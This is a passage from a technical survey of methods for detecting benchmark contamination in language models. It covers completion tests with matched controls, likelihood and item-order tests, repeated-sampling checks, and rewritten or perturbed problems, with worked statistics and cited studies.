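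Anand then checked whether flags were more common for problems that occurred in the training data. No searchable index exists for Olmo 3's data, so Anand searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem. The search found 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Most copies were in specialized mathematics data, from which Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark text, so Anand looked separately at the 28 problems found in ordinary web text. Olmo 3 was flagged on one of these, and on 16 of the 163 problems that the search didn't find. These results give no sign that Olmo 3's flags reflect exposure. They also don't show that exposure lowers the flag rate, because if both groups had the same rate of about 10%, one flag or none among 28 problems would occur about a fifth of the time.

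Anand recommends exact match, prefixes of at most 60% and remainders of at least 15 words. With a 60% prefix, only 160 of the 500 MATH-500 problems leave a remainder that long, and a benchmark of one-sentence questions would have hardly any such problems.

### Completing text that was removed from training

A long exact completion is much harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't prove that the training data contained that exact text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half a 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40% of them.

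The main reason was near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues looked up a random selection of the sequences that survived and found slightly different copies of every one in the training data. When they deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new model completed only about 1%. Most of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively arriving at the same text as a human author. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorized sequences were copyright notices and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

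Liu and colleagues also produced such completions on purpose. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen and trained the models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one setting, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original word for word. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark this way, and a search for shared n-grams would find nothing.

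Cooper and colleagues reply that these results don't make completion unreliable as evidence of memorization. In their view, a model that trained on a near-duplicate has effectively seen the text, so Liu and colleagues' deleted sequences were not unseen. The two groups largely agree on the facts, since Liu and colleagues describe many of the sequences as de facto members of the training set. For a benchmark, a successful completion doesn't show whether the near-duplicate was an edited copy of the test question or legitimate source material.

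### The conformal test with 99 controls

Cooper and colleagues' conformal test compares each suspected text with matched controls. The auditor gives every text a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the real remainder after the prefix. For a candidate text and N controls, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If an auditor has 99 controls and two of them score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is (1 + 2) / 100, or 0.03. The auditor would claim memorization at an accepted false-positive rate of 5%, but not at 1%. If the candidate is unseen, like the controls, and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 texts, so it lands in the top five at most 5% of the time. Including tied controls in the count can only raise the p-value, which makes the test more cautious.

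With 99 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when the candidate outscores all of them. To claim memorization at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs at least 999 controls, however striking the completion is.

The AIME figures from Wu and colleagues show how controls affect the significance of an exact completion. If the 30 problems from 2025 serve as controls for those from 2024, an exact completion of a 2024 problem by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a 60% prefix has a p-value of 1/31, or about 0.03, because the model completed none of the controls. With an 80% prefix, it completed five of them, so the p-value rises to 6/31, or about 0.19.

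The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls, so the false-positive rate for a particular small set can be well above the limit. With 99 controls and a 1% limit, the threshold is the highest control score. If the scores are independent and continuous, the true false-positive rate of that threshold exceeds 1% for about 37% of possible control sets, and 3% for about 5% of them. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, keeping the chance of any false claim among 500 benchmark items below 5% requires 9,999 controls, while a yearly contest like the AIME supplies 30.

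In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, OLMo 2 32B correctly continued unseen passages for 10 tokens about 24% as often as it did passages from its training data. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have counted every match as memorization. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because so many continuations of unseen passages were easy to predict. A 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 1.06% of the training passages were memorized according to the 10-token test and 2.64% according to the 50-token test.

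The guarantee holds only if the controls are truly unseen and resemble the candidates in everything else that affects the score. If the model saw some controls in training, the test becomes too cautious. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the training cutoff, and most of them had very high scores. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. A mismatch between controls and candidates is more dangerous, because controls that are harder to predict than the candidates set the threshold too low and lead to false claims of memorization.

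### Controls for code and proofs

Matched controls are hardest to find when the prompt determines the answer. In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat a passage from the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of unseen ones, so success was not evidence of memorization. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) describes milder cases in programming, such as a completion that only has to close a bracket or repeat code from a few lines earlier.

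A benchmark prompt for a short function usually states what the function must do and its inputs. Suppose an auditor finds 99 unseen functions whose prompts constrain the answer just as tightly, and the model reproduces the reference code for 70 of them. A match on the benchmark item then has a p-value of 0.71, so the auditor has no grounds to claim contamination. Now suppose the auditor uses 99 unseen functions from ordinary software projects, which leave the programmer more freedom, and the model reproduces only two. The same match has a p-value of 0.03, and the auditor may conclude that the model memorized code that most programmers would write. The controls must therefore match the benchmark in how tightly the prompt constrains the answer, not just in language and length.

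Another approach keeps the functions the same and changes the model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compared Olmo 3 32B before and after a late training stage that included certain Python functions. Both versions were given each function's opening line and some preceding code. The later version reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%. If the earlier version had never seen the functions, a match would be only 1.3 times as likely from a model that had trained on them as from one that hadn't. But the earlier version may have seen near-identical code in its own training, in which case 1.2% would overstate how often matches happen by coincidence. The later version had also trained on a lot of other code, so some of its extra matches may come from greater skill.

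Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had written differently from the original but with the same behavior. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and checked whether at least 80% of the results agreed. Across four models and five languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of functions met this standard after exposure but not before, and did so without closely matching the original text. The functions contained details such as hard-coded business rules, which a programmer couldn't infer from the opening line. This method wouldn't work for most benchmark problems, because the prompt specifies the behavior and every correct solution would count as a match.

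Auditors can also compare different models on the same tasks, as Anand did. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build 186 software projects from specifications and measured what share of the 12-token runs in their code also occurred in the original project. The share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 projects for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on none for eight other models. If the specifications alone forced this much overlap, the other models should have shown it too, so the three Claude models had probably memorized parts of the original code. However, high overlap was far from guaranteeing a working project, so it doesn't show that the models reached correct answers through recall.

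For short functions, an auditor can test whether the model completes the benchmark's description of the task, because the author chose the description's wording more freely than the code. Good controls would be unpublished descriptions by the same authors in the same style, but few benchmarks have them.

An auditor can test the statement of a contest problem that asks for a proof against later problems from the same contest, but the proof itself is harder to test. Cooper and colleagues point out that no unseen Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle can serve as a control for the published ones, and the proof of a classic theorem also lacks a matched control. Textbooks have explained the classic proof in many wordings, so it is easier to predict than the proof of a new theorem. A threshold based on new proofs would therefore be too low, and a model that had learned the classic argument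 from textbooks could appear to have memorized the benchmark's copy. Cooper and colleagues accept such imperfect controls if the auditor states the comparison openly. The auditor could then claim only that the model predicts the classic proof more easily than new ones.

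## Likelihood and repeated-sampling tests on deliberately contaminated models

Researchers who train a model can choose which benchmark items it sees. If they add a random half of a benchmark to the training data and withhold the rest, they can measure both of a contamination test's error rates by counting false positives among the withheld items and misses among the included ones. An audit of a finished model rarely gives both rates, because outsiders don't know which benchmark items the model saw, and items it can't have seen are usually newer. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that included and withheld items from the same benchmarks avoid this difference in age, as long as researchers don't assign them to groups by date.

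Testing clean models can also reveal unexpected false positives. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compares models' scores on original and paraphrased items. Its method flagged 62% to 86% of deliberately contaminated models, depending on the kind of contamination, and none of the control models, which had trained only on the benchmarks' practice questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 percentage points higher on the original items because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Without clean models for comparison, the method would have mistaken this gap for contamination.

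### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the text has n tokens and the model gives token i a probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training on a text makes it more probable, so an auditor flags texts with low perplexity. Min-K% Prob uses only the most surprising tokens:

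Min-K% Prob = average of ln pᵢ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pᵢ

An unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, so the auditor flags texts whose score is unusually high.

Suppose a model gives eight tokens of a ten-token text a probability of 0.9 and the other two a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is 2.7 and, with k = 20, the Min-K% score is −4.6. If training on the text raises the two low probabilities to 0.1, the perplexity falls to 1.7 and the Min-K% score rises to −2.3. Now suppose the model has never seen a canonical answer but gives each of its ten tokens a probability of 0.9. The answer's perplexity is 1.1 and its Min-K% score is −0.1, so on both tests it looks more like training data than the text the model did train on.

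Differences between seen and unseen texts can make such tests look better than they are. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference attacks, examined six datasets assembled after the models were trained. In all six, a simple word-counting classifier found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts without using a model's output. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also attributes most apparent successes on large language models to such shortcuts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why the tests do little better than guessing when the comparison is fair. A model is often trained only once on each text in a huge dataset, which may leave little trace, and unseen texts share many n-grams with seen ones.

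Puerto and colleagues found that the tests can still work when an auditor pools many documents, but pooling helps some tests more than others. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tried to identify whole datasets in the training data of 11 models, with thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of unseen datasets.

| Test | Unseen datasets flagged | Seen datasets flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | 11 of 179 | 21 of 129 | 2.6 |
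| Min-K% Prob | 10 of 179 | 16 of 129 | 2.2 |
| CoDeC | 9 of 179 | 110 of 129 | 17 |
| The study's own method, LCS | 9 of 179 | 116 of 129 | 18 |

CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset before each item and counts how often this lowers the model's confidence. The example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model but adds little if the model was trained on it. LCS needs only the model's outputs. Six of its nine false positives were in a set of patents from 2025, perhaps because patents contain so much stock language.

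In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried CoDeC and two other pooled tests on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the training and test portions of a dataset, so a high score on a benchmark may only mean that the model had seen similar material.

LLM Dataset Inference, another of the three, combines several likelihood scores and tests whether they indicate more prior exposure to a suspect set than to a reference set that the model hasn't seen. It was correct in all 16 cases on posts from Hacker News and Stack Exchange, where the reference texts closely matched the suspect ones. Zarzecki and colleagues then applied it to the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, using each benchmark's test questions as the reference. The method identified the practice questions as training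 data for OLMo 2 at all three model sizes, although the model had trained on neither set. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

### The item-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for separate reference texts by comparing a benchmark with shuffled versions of itself. Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, and a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order. The test has five steps:

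1. Cut the published list into consecutive blocks, for example 1,000 items into 50 blocks of 20.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each block about 50 times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. For each block, calculate s = ln p(published order) − average of ln p(shuffled orders).
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average of s over all blocks is above zero.

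The published and shuffled versions contain the same questions and answers, so subtracting their scores removes the effect of how predictable those items are. This makes the test useful when answers have one standard form. Twenty items can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so even with one-word answers, a model could not work out a block's order by solving its questions. If the published order is arbitrary, the false-positive rate approaches the chosen significance level as the number of blocks grows.

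To measure how often the test misses contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They shuffled the items within each of ten test sets, which had 500 to 1,533 items, and added each set to the training data between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that occurred once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the sets that occurred ten times or more, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

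Oren and colleagues also ran the test on five public models and eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With nearly 40 tests, a value that low would turn up by chance about 4% of the time, and they advise caution. They suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 parts weren't in arbitrary order, because the test flagged models that couldn't have been trained on them. Some files, for example, number their items or contain duplicates.

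This problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several of them in three instruction-tuned models at a significance level of 0.001. One was XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability because the same paragraph is already in its context. However, grouping alone doesn't explain why the test did not flag the base version of Gemma.

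The test also misses contamination if the training data contained the items separately or in another order. A positive result shows that the model trained on the file, but not that it remembers any particular answer. Like randomized answer keys, the test depends on an arbitrary choice by the benchmark's makers. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their items and announce it.

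### CDD and repeated answers

Perplexity and the order test need the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only generated text. It assumes that a model that has memorized an answer will keep producing it, even when random sampling gives it the chance to write something else. The auditor:

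1. generates one answer by greedy decoding;
2. generates 50 more at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that lets the model sometimes choose less probable tokens;
3. cuts all answers to 100 tokens and counts how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each sample into the greedy answer;
4. calculates the "peakedness", which is the share of samples whose edit count is at most 5% of the length of the longest answer;
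5. flags the item if the peakedness exceeds a threshold, originally 0.01.

One close match among 50 samples gives a peakedness of 0.02, which is enough to flag the item. If an unexposed model has a 5% chance of repeating its greedy answer in each sample, the item will be flagged 92% of the time.

A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of a function returning the larger of two numbers, 70% of unexposed programmers write the same form. A model with the same habits and consistent names would have a peakedness of about 0.7. Any competent model asked what year the Berlin Wall fell would have a peakedness close to 1. Both exposure and skill make a model repeat itself, so repetition can't distinguish them when there are few correct answers.

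CDD can also miss contamination, as *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found with three small Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela fine-tuned the models on problems from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. For GSM8K and MATH, 100 randomly chosen problems were contaminated and 100 were kept clean; for HumanEval, there were 32 of each. Each contaminated problem appeared 1, 5 or 10 times in the training set. The models went through that set at least three times, so they saw every contaminated problem at least three times.

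The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that each test classified correctly for the largest model after three passes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Parameters trained | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter (0.2% of the model's size) | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| Large adapter (6%) | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| Large adapter | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
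| All | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Across all three benchmarks, CDD exceeded 55% in 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity did so in 26 and Min-K% Prob in 25. In every condition where any of these tests worked, the likelihood tests did better than CDD. When all parameters were trained on ten copies, CDD reached 96% on GSM8K but only 72% on HumanEval and 51% on MATH.

The 55% cutoff is too low, because Sela tuned the thresholds on the same problems used to measure accuracy. With that procedure, an uninformative score would average about 54% accuracy on 200 problems and 57% on HumanEval's 64. Chance could therefore explain perplexity's 58% in the first row, but not its 100%. In nine random splits of GSM8K, with the small adapter and ten copies, perplexity averaged 76% and CDD 50%.

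These results are close to a best case for the likelihood tests, since the models had just trained repeatedly on a small set that included the test problems. We can also learn little from them about CDD's false positives on canonical answers, because a model with 410 million parameters can rarely solve these problems, so its answers to the clean ones vary. Even on a contaminated problem about crayons, the model with the small adapter answered 42 and then 38, when the correct answer was 29. Measuring false positives would require a model that can solve the clean problems. Dong and colleagues reported better results for CDD on models with 7 billion parameters, and Sela warns against extending the new findings to larger models.

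### Cross-Context Verification

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, uses repetition to look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified. The method assumes that a model recalling a fix will write the same patch in every session, while a model that reasons will write different ones. Song gave nine tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 in five separate sessions each, 45 runs in all. The temperature was 0, so any variation came from small irregularities in the computing hardware and infrastructure. The contamination score is:

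score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − σ)

Here g is the five patches' average similarity to the gold patch, d is how much the patches differ from one another, and σ is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination. Three tasks scored 1.000, 0.956 and 0.641, and the other six scored between 0.368 and 0.529.

Song reports perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions, with a p-value of 0.012. But Song used the same runs to decide which solutions were contaminated, so the result is circular. Before the experiment, Song had labelled three tasks as suspect because of reports about other models. Those tasks scored 1.000, 0.956 and 0.509. With these labels, the same statistical test gives a p-value of 4/84, or about 0.048. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which fixes were in the model's training data, so the false-positive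 and false-negative rates can't be calculated.

The formula also penalizes consistency. If all five patches are identical, the last two terms add up to 0.5, and a similarity of just 0.2 to the gold patch is enough to flag the task. A solver that writes the canonical fix every time gets the maximum score of 1, even if it has never seen the fix.

This may have happened with the task that scored 1.000, django-11451. It comes from a ticket by Augustin, titled *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, which Django's developers resolved in pull request 11451. The ticket quotes most of the function and suggests adding two lines:

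```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The model received the issue text, so it could have produced the same patch five times by following the suggestion in it. It had to know which file to edit, but it could have learned that from ordinary copies of Django.

The task that scored 0.956, django-11099, is similar. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse calls the required change trivial and suggests a new pattern for checking usernames. Django's current pattern differs from the suggestion only at the start, where it keeps the original `^` instead of `\A`. A patch with `\A` would suggest that the model had followed the ticket, while one with `^` would be only weak evidence of recall, because a programmer making the smallest possible change would write the same thing.

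Song also treats the absence of reasoning before the patch as a sign of recall, but a two-line fix stated in the ticket needs no analysis. Short outputs are also more likely to be identical across runs. If each token had a 0.1% chance of differing from the first run, four further runs would all match the first about 54% of the time for a 154-token output, the average for django-11451, but only 1% of the time for a 1,156-token output, as on one of the unflagged tasks. Running the method on one-line fixes written after the model's training would show how often it flags answers the model reached independently.

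### How exposure raises scores

Deliberate contamination can also show how much exposure improves a model's score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks and kept 10,000 questions out of training. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those that appeared four times in training and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

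Contamination takes many more copies of the test set to raise accuracy when models must generate solutions. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed close to that of clean models with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around 100, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. When the researchers rephrased the problems without changing the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, which shows that the models had memorized the wording.

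A small change in probabilities can be enough for a model to choose the right option, but to write out a memorized solution it has to get almost every token right. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, the model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Random sampling makes errors more likely. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 40. These errors may also explain some of CDD's misses, since CDD samples at a temperature of 0.8.

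Likelihood can change well before accuracy does, so a likelihood test may detect exposure that has not yet raised the score. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all of Schaeffer and colleagues' models predicted its text better than the researchers estimated a clean model with unlimited computing power would. They extrapolated that estimate from a handful of small models, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

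### How the effect fades and returns

Accuracy gains from contamination can disappear as training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues contaminated a model with 124 million parameters early in training and then continued with clean data. After another 100 training tokens per parameter, five times a widely used guideline for efficient training, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the gains were gone.

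OLMo-7B showed similar forgetting. Four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* also observed forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five units of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, while intermediate numbers did not. The researchers suspect this is because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

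Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. After T steps, the share of an earlier update that remains is:

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ the strength of the decay. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. They used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This is only a rough guide, because early data can influence what a model learns later.

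A score gain from contamination can also return after it has faded. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) compared contaminated and clean models on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The gain could be close to zero after 25 billion tokens of further training, but it came back after fine-tuning on worked examples and after reinforcement learning, although neither stage used contaminated data. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also raised them on related benchmarks that the model had not seen, so part of that gain may reflect a more general skill.

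Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also have the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems made their models better at predicting the test set's solutions if they had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, and worse if they had seen more. The heavily contaminated models lost more through forgetting than they gained in skill. However, these models were very small, and the researchers measured likelihood, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim measured scores. Later training can also weaken the signals that detectors rely on, so Anand recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence against contamination.

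## Rewritten and perturbed problems

A model that can work out a problem should also solve an equivalent version of it, whereas a memorized answer helps only if it is still correct for the changed problem. Evaluators can therefore look for contamination by changing the problems and running the model again, without access to the training data or the model's token probabilities.

Different kinds of changes to a problem remove different things. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The table shows four ways to change this problem.

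| Change | Example | Answer | What no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Both of James's friends receive three pages from him twice a week | 624 | Recall that depends on the exact wording |
| New numbers | Five pages, three friends | 1,560 | The stored answer |
| New logic | The second friend gets only one letter a week | 468 | The stored method |
| New problem of the same kind | Lee buys six shares at $40 and wants to make $24. At what price should he sell each share? | $44 | Anything specific to the original problem |

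None of these changes removes a model's general skill at such problems, even if the model gained it by training on thousands of closely related ones. Exposure to the original problem can also help with the altered version, because a model that has stored the method for the letter problem can reuse it with new numbers. The gap between the scores on the two versions may therefore understate how much the model gained from the leak.

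### Drops in accuracy

Lower accuracy on the new version is weak evidence of contamination, because the new version may be harder. On HellaSwag, as described earlier, paraphrasing alone lowered clean models' accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 original problems and 74% of 500 rewrites. If the two sets are separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

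√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.0265

Dividing the gap of 0.06 by 0.0265 gives a z-score of about 2.3. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 2% of the time.

When each rewrite comes from one of the originals, an evaluator can make the test more sensitive by comparing each original with its rewrite. Suppose the model solves both versions of 350 problems, only the original of 50, only the rewrite of 20, and neither version of 80. The scores are still 80% and 74%, but only the 70 problems with mixed results tell us about the gap, and z rises to (50 − 20) / √70, or about 3.6.

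Neither calculation shows what caused the gap. If comparable models that never saw the benchmark also lose 4 points on the rewrites, contamination could explain only the remaining 2. Those 2 points are 0.8 standard errors in the unpaired calculation and 1.2 in the paired one, so they are within noise, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the other models' scores.

Equal scores on the original and rewritten problems don't rule out contamination either. A model that can solve both versions unaided will score the same on both, whether or not it has memorized the answers to the originals.

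### New and regenerated school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took unusual care to match the difficulty of GSM8K. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K, without help from language models. The share problem in the table is one of them. They asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k or 4.1 from GSM8K in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder.

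The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a 2-point gap but not an 8-point one. These scores are out of date, since the best models already solved over 95% of GSM8K by mid-2024.

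GSM1k also shows that a drop is only weakly related to exposure. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, as a rough indicator of whether it had seen them. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability and had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also cause a drop without leaking any test problem, for instance by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

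Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of inflated scores. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned only that model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems regardless of what was in their training data.

A program can generate variants more easily than people can write new problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B solved 87.0% of the originals and 79.1% of the 5,000 variants, while GPT-4o solved 95.0% and 94.9%. Changing only the names made much less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't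 reason logically.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, raises two objections. The first concerns sample size. A model that solves 87 of 100 problems could have a true accuracy from about 79% to 92%, so even Gemma's score on the variants is barely compatible with no change. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the scores on the originals as exact when they tested the drops. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions.

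The other objection is that the variants need harder arithmetic. In one published template, the original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can never generate the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different sizes. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original's and 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates are based on this one template.

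Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open language models. Their statistical model accounts for the link between an original and its variants by giving each template its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests. They also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining significant results. When they tried four new formats for the worked examples in the prompt, five of the eight models showed no significant change in any of them. An effect that depends so much on prompt format is poor evidence of stored answers, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that a drop is zero.

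### Clauses that may or may not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy dropped much more when they added a clause meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are "a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when problems included such clauses.

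*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun in March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was then a frontier model. The original problems with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems and GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One that failed gave last month's price beside the current one, so a sensible reader might wonder which to use. On the full set, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 problems whose clauses passed, it was 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

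The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out, so model improvements can't explain why the drop disappeared. The filter may have kept clauses that are unusually easy to ignore, and 117 problems are too few to detect a small effect. Even so, an evaluator who alters a problem has to check that it still has one defensible answer before counting a different answer as a model error.

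### Answers that fit only the original

A more specific sign of contamination is that the model gives the original problem's answer to an altered problem. If someone changes the letter problem to five pages and three friends, the correct answer becomes 1,560. A model that still answers 624 is probably recalling the number from memory, because ordinary slips, such as forgetting that James writes twice a week, lead to other numbers.

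When the evaluator changes the logic of a problem but keeps the numbers, the original answer is weaker evidence of contamination, because a reader who overlooks the change will reach it too. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides examples. Twelve doctoral students altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, each in two ways. The simple changes leave the original method intact, while the hard changes make it fail but keep nearly the same wording. Both change the answer.

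| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The drops on the hard changes are weak evidence of contamination, since those problems require more advanced mathematics by design. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model gave the original problem's answer to the altered one. For all but three of the 18 models, such answers made up less than 10% of errors on the hard changes. When they read the responses, they found only one pair of problems for which a model had written the same response twice. In the other cases, the models had worked through the problem but ignored the changed condition.

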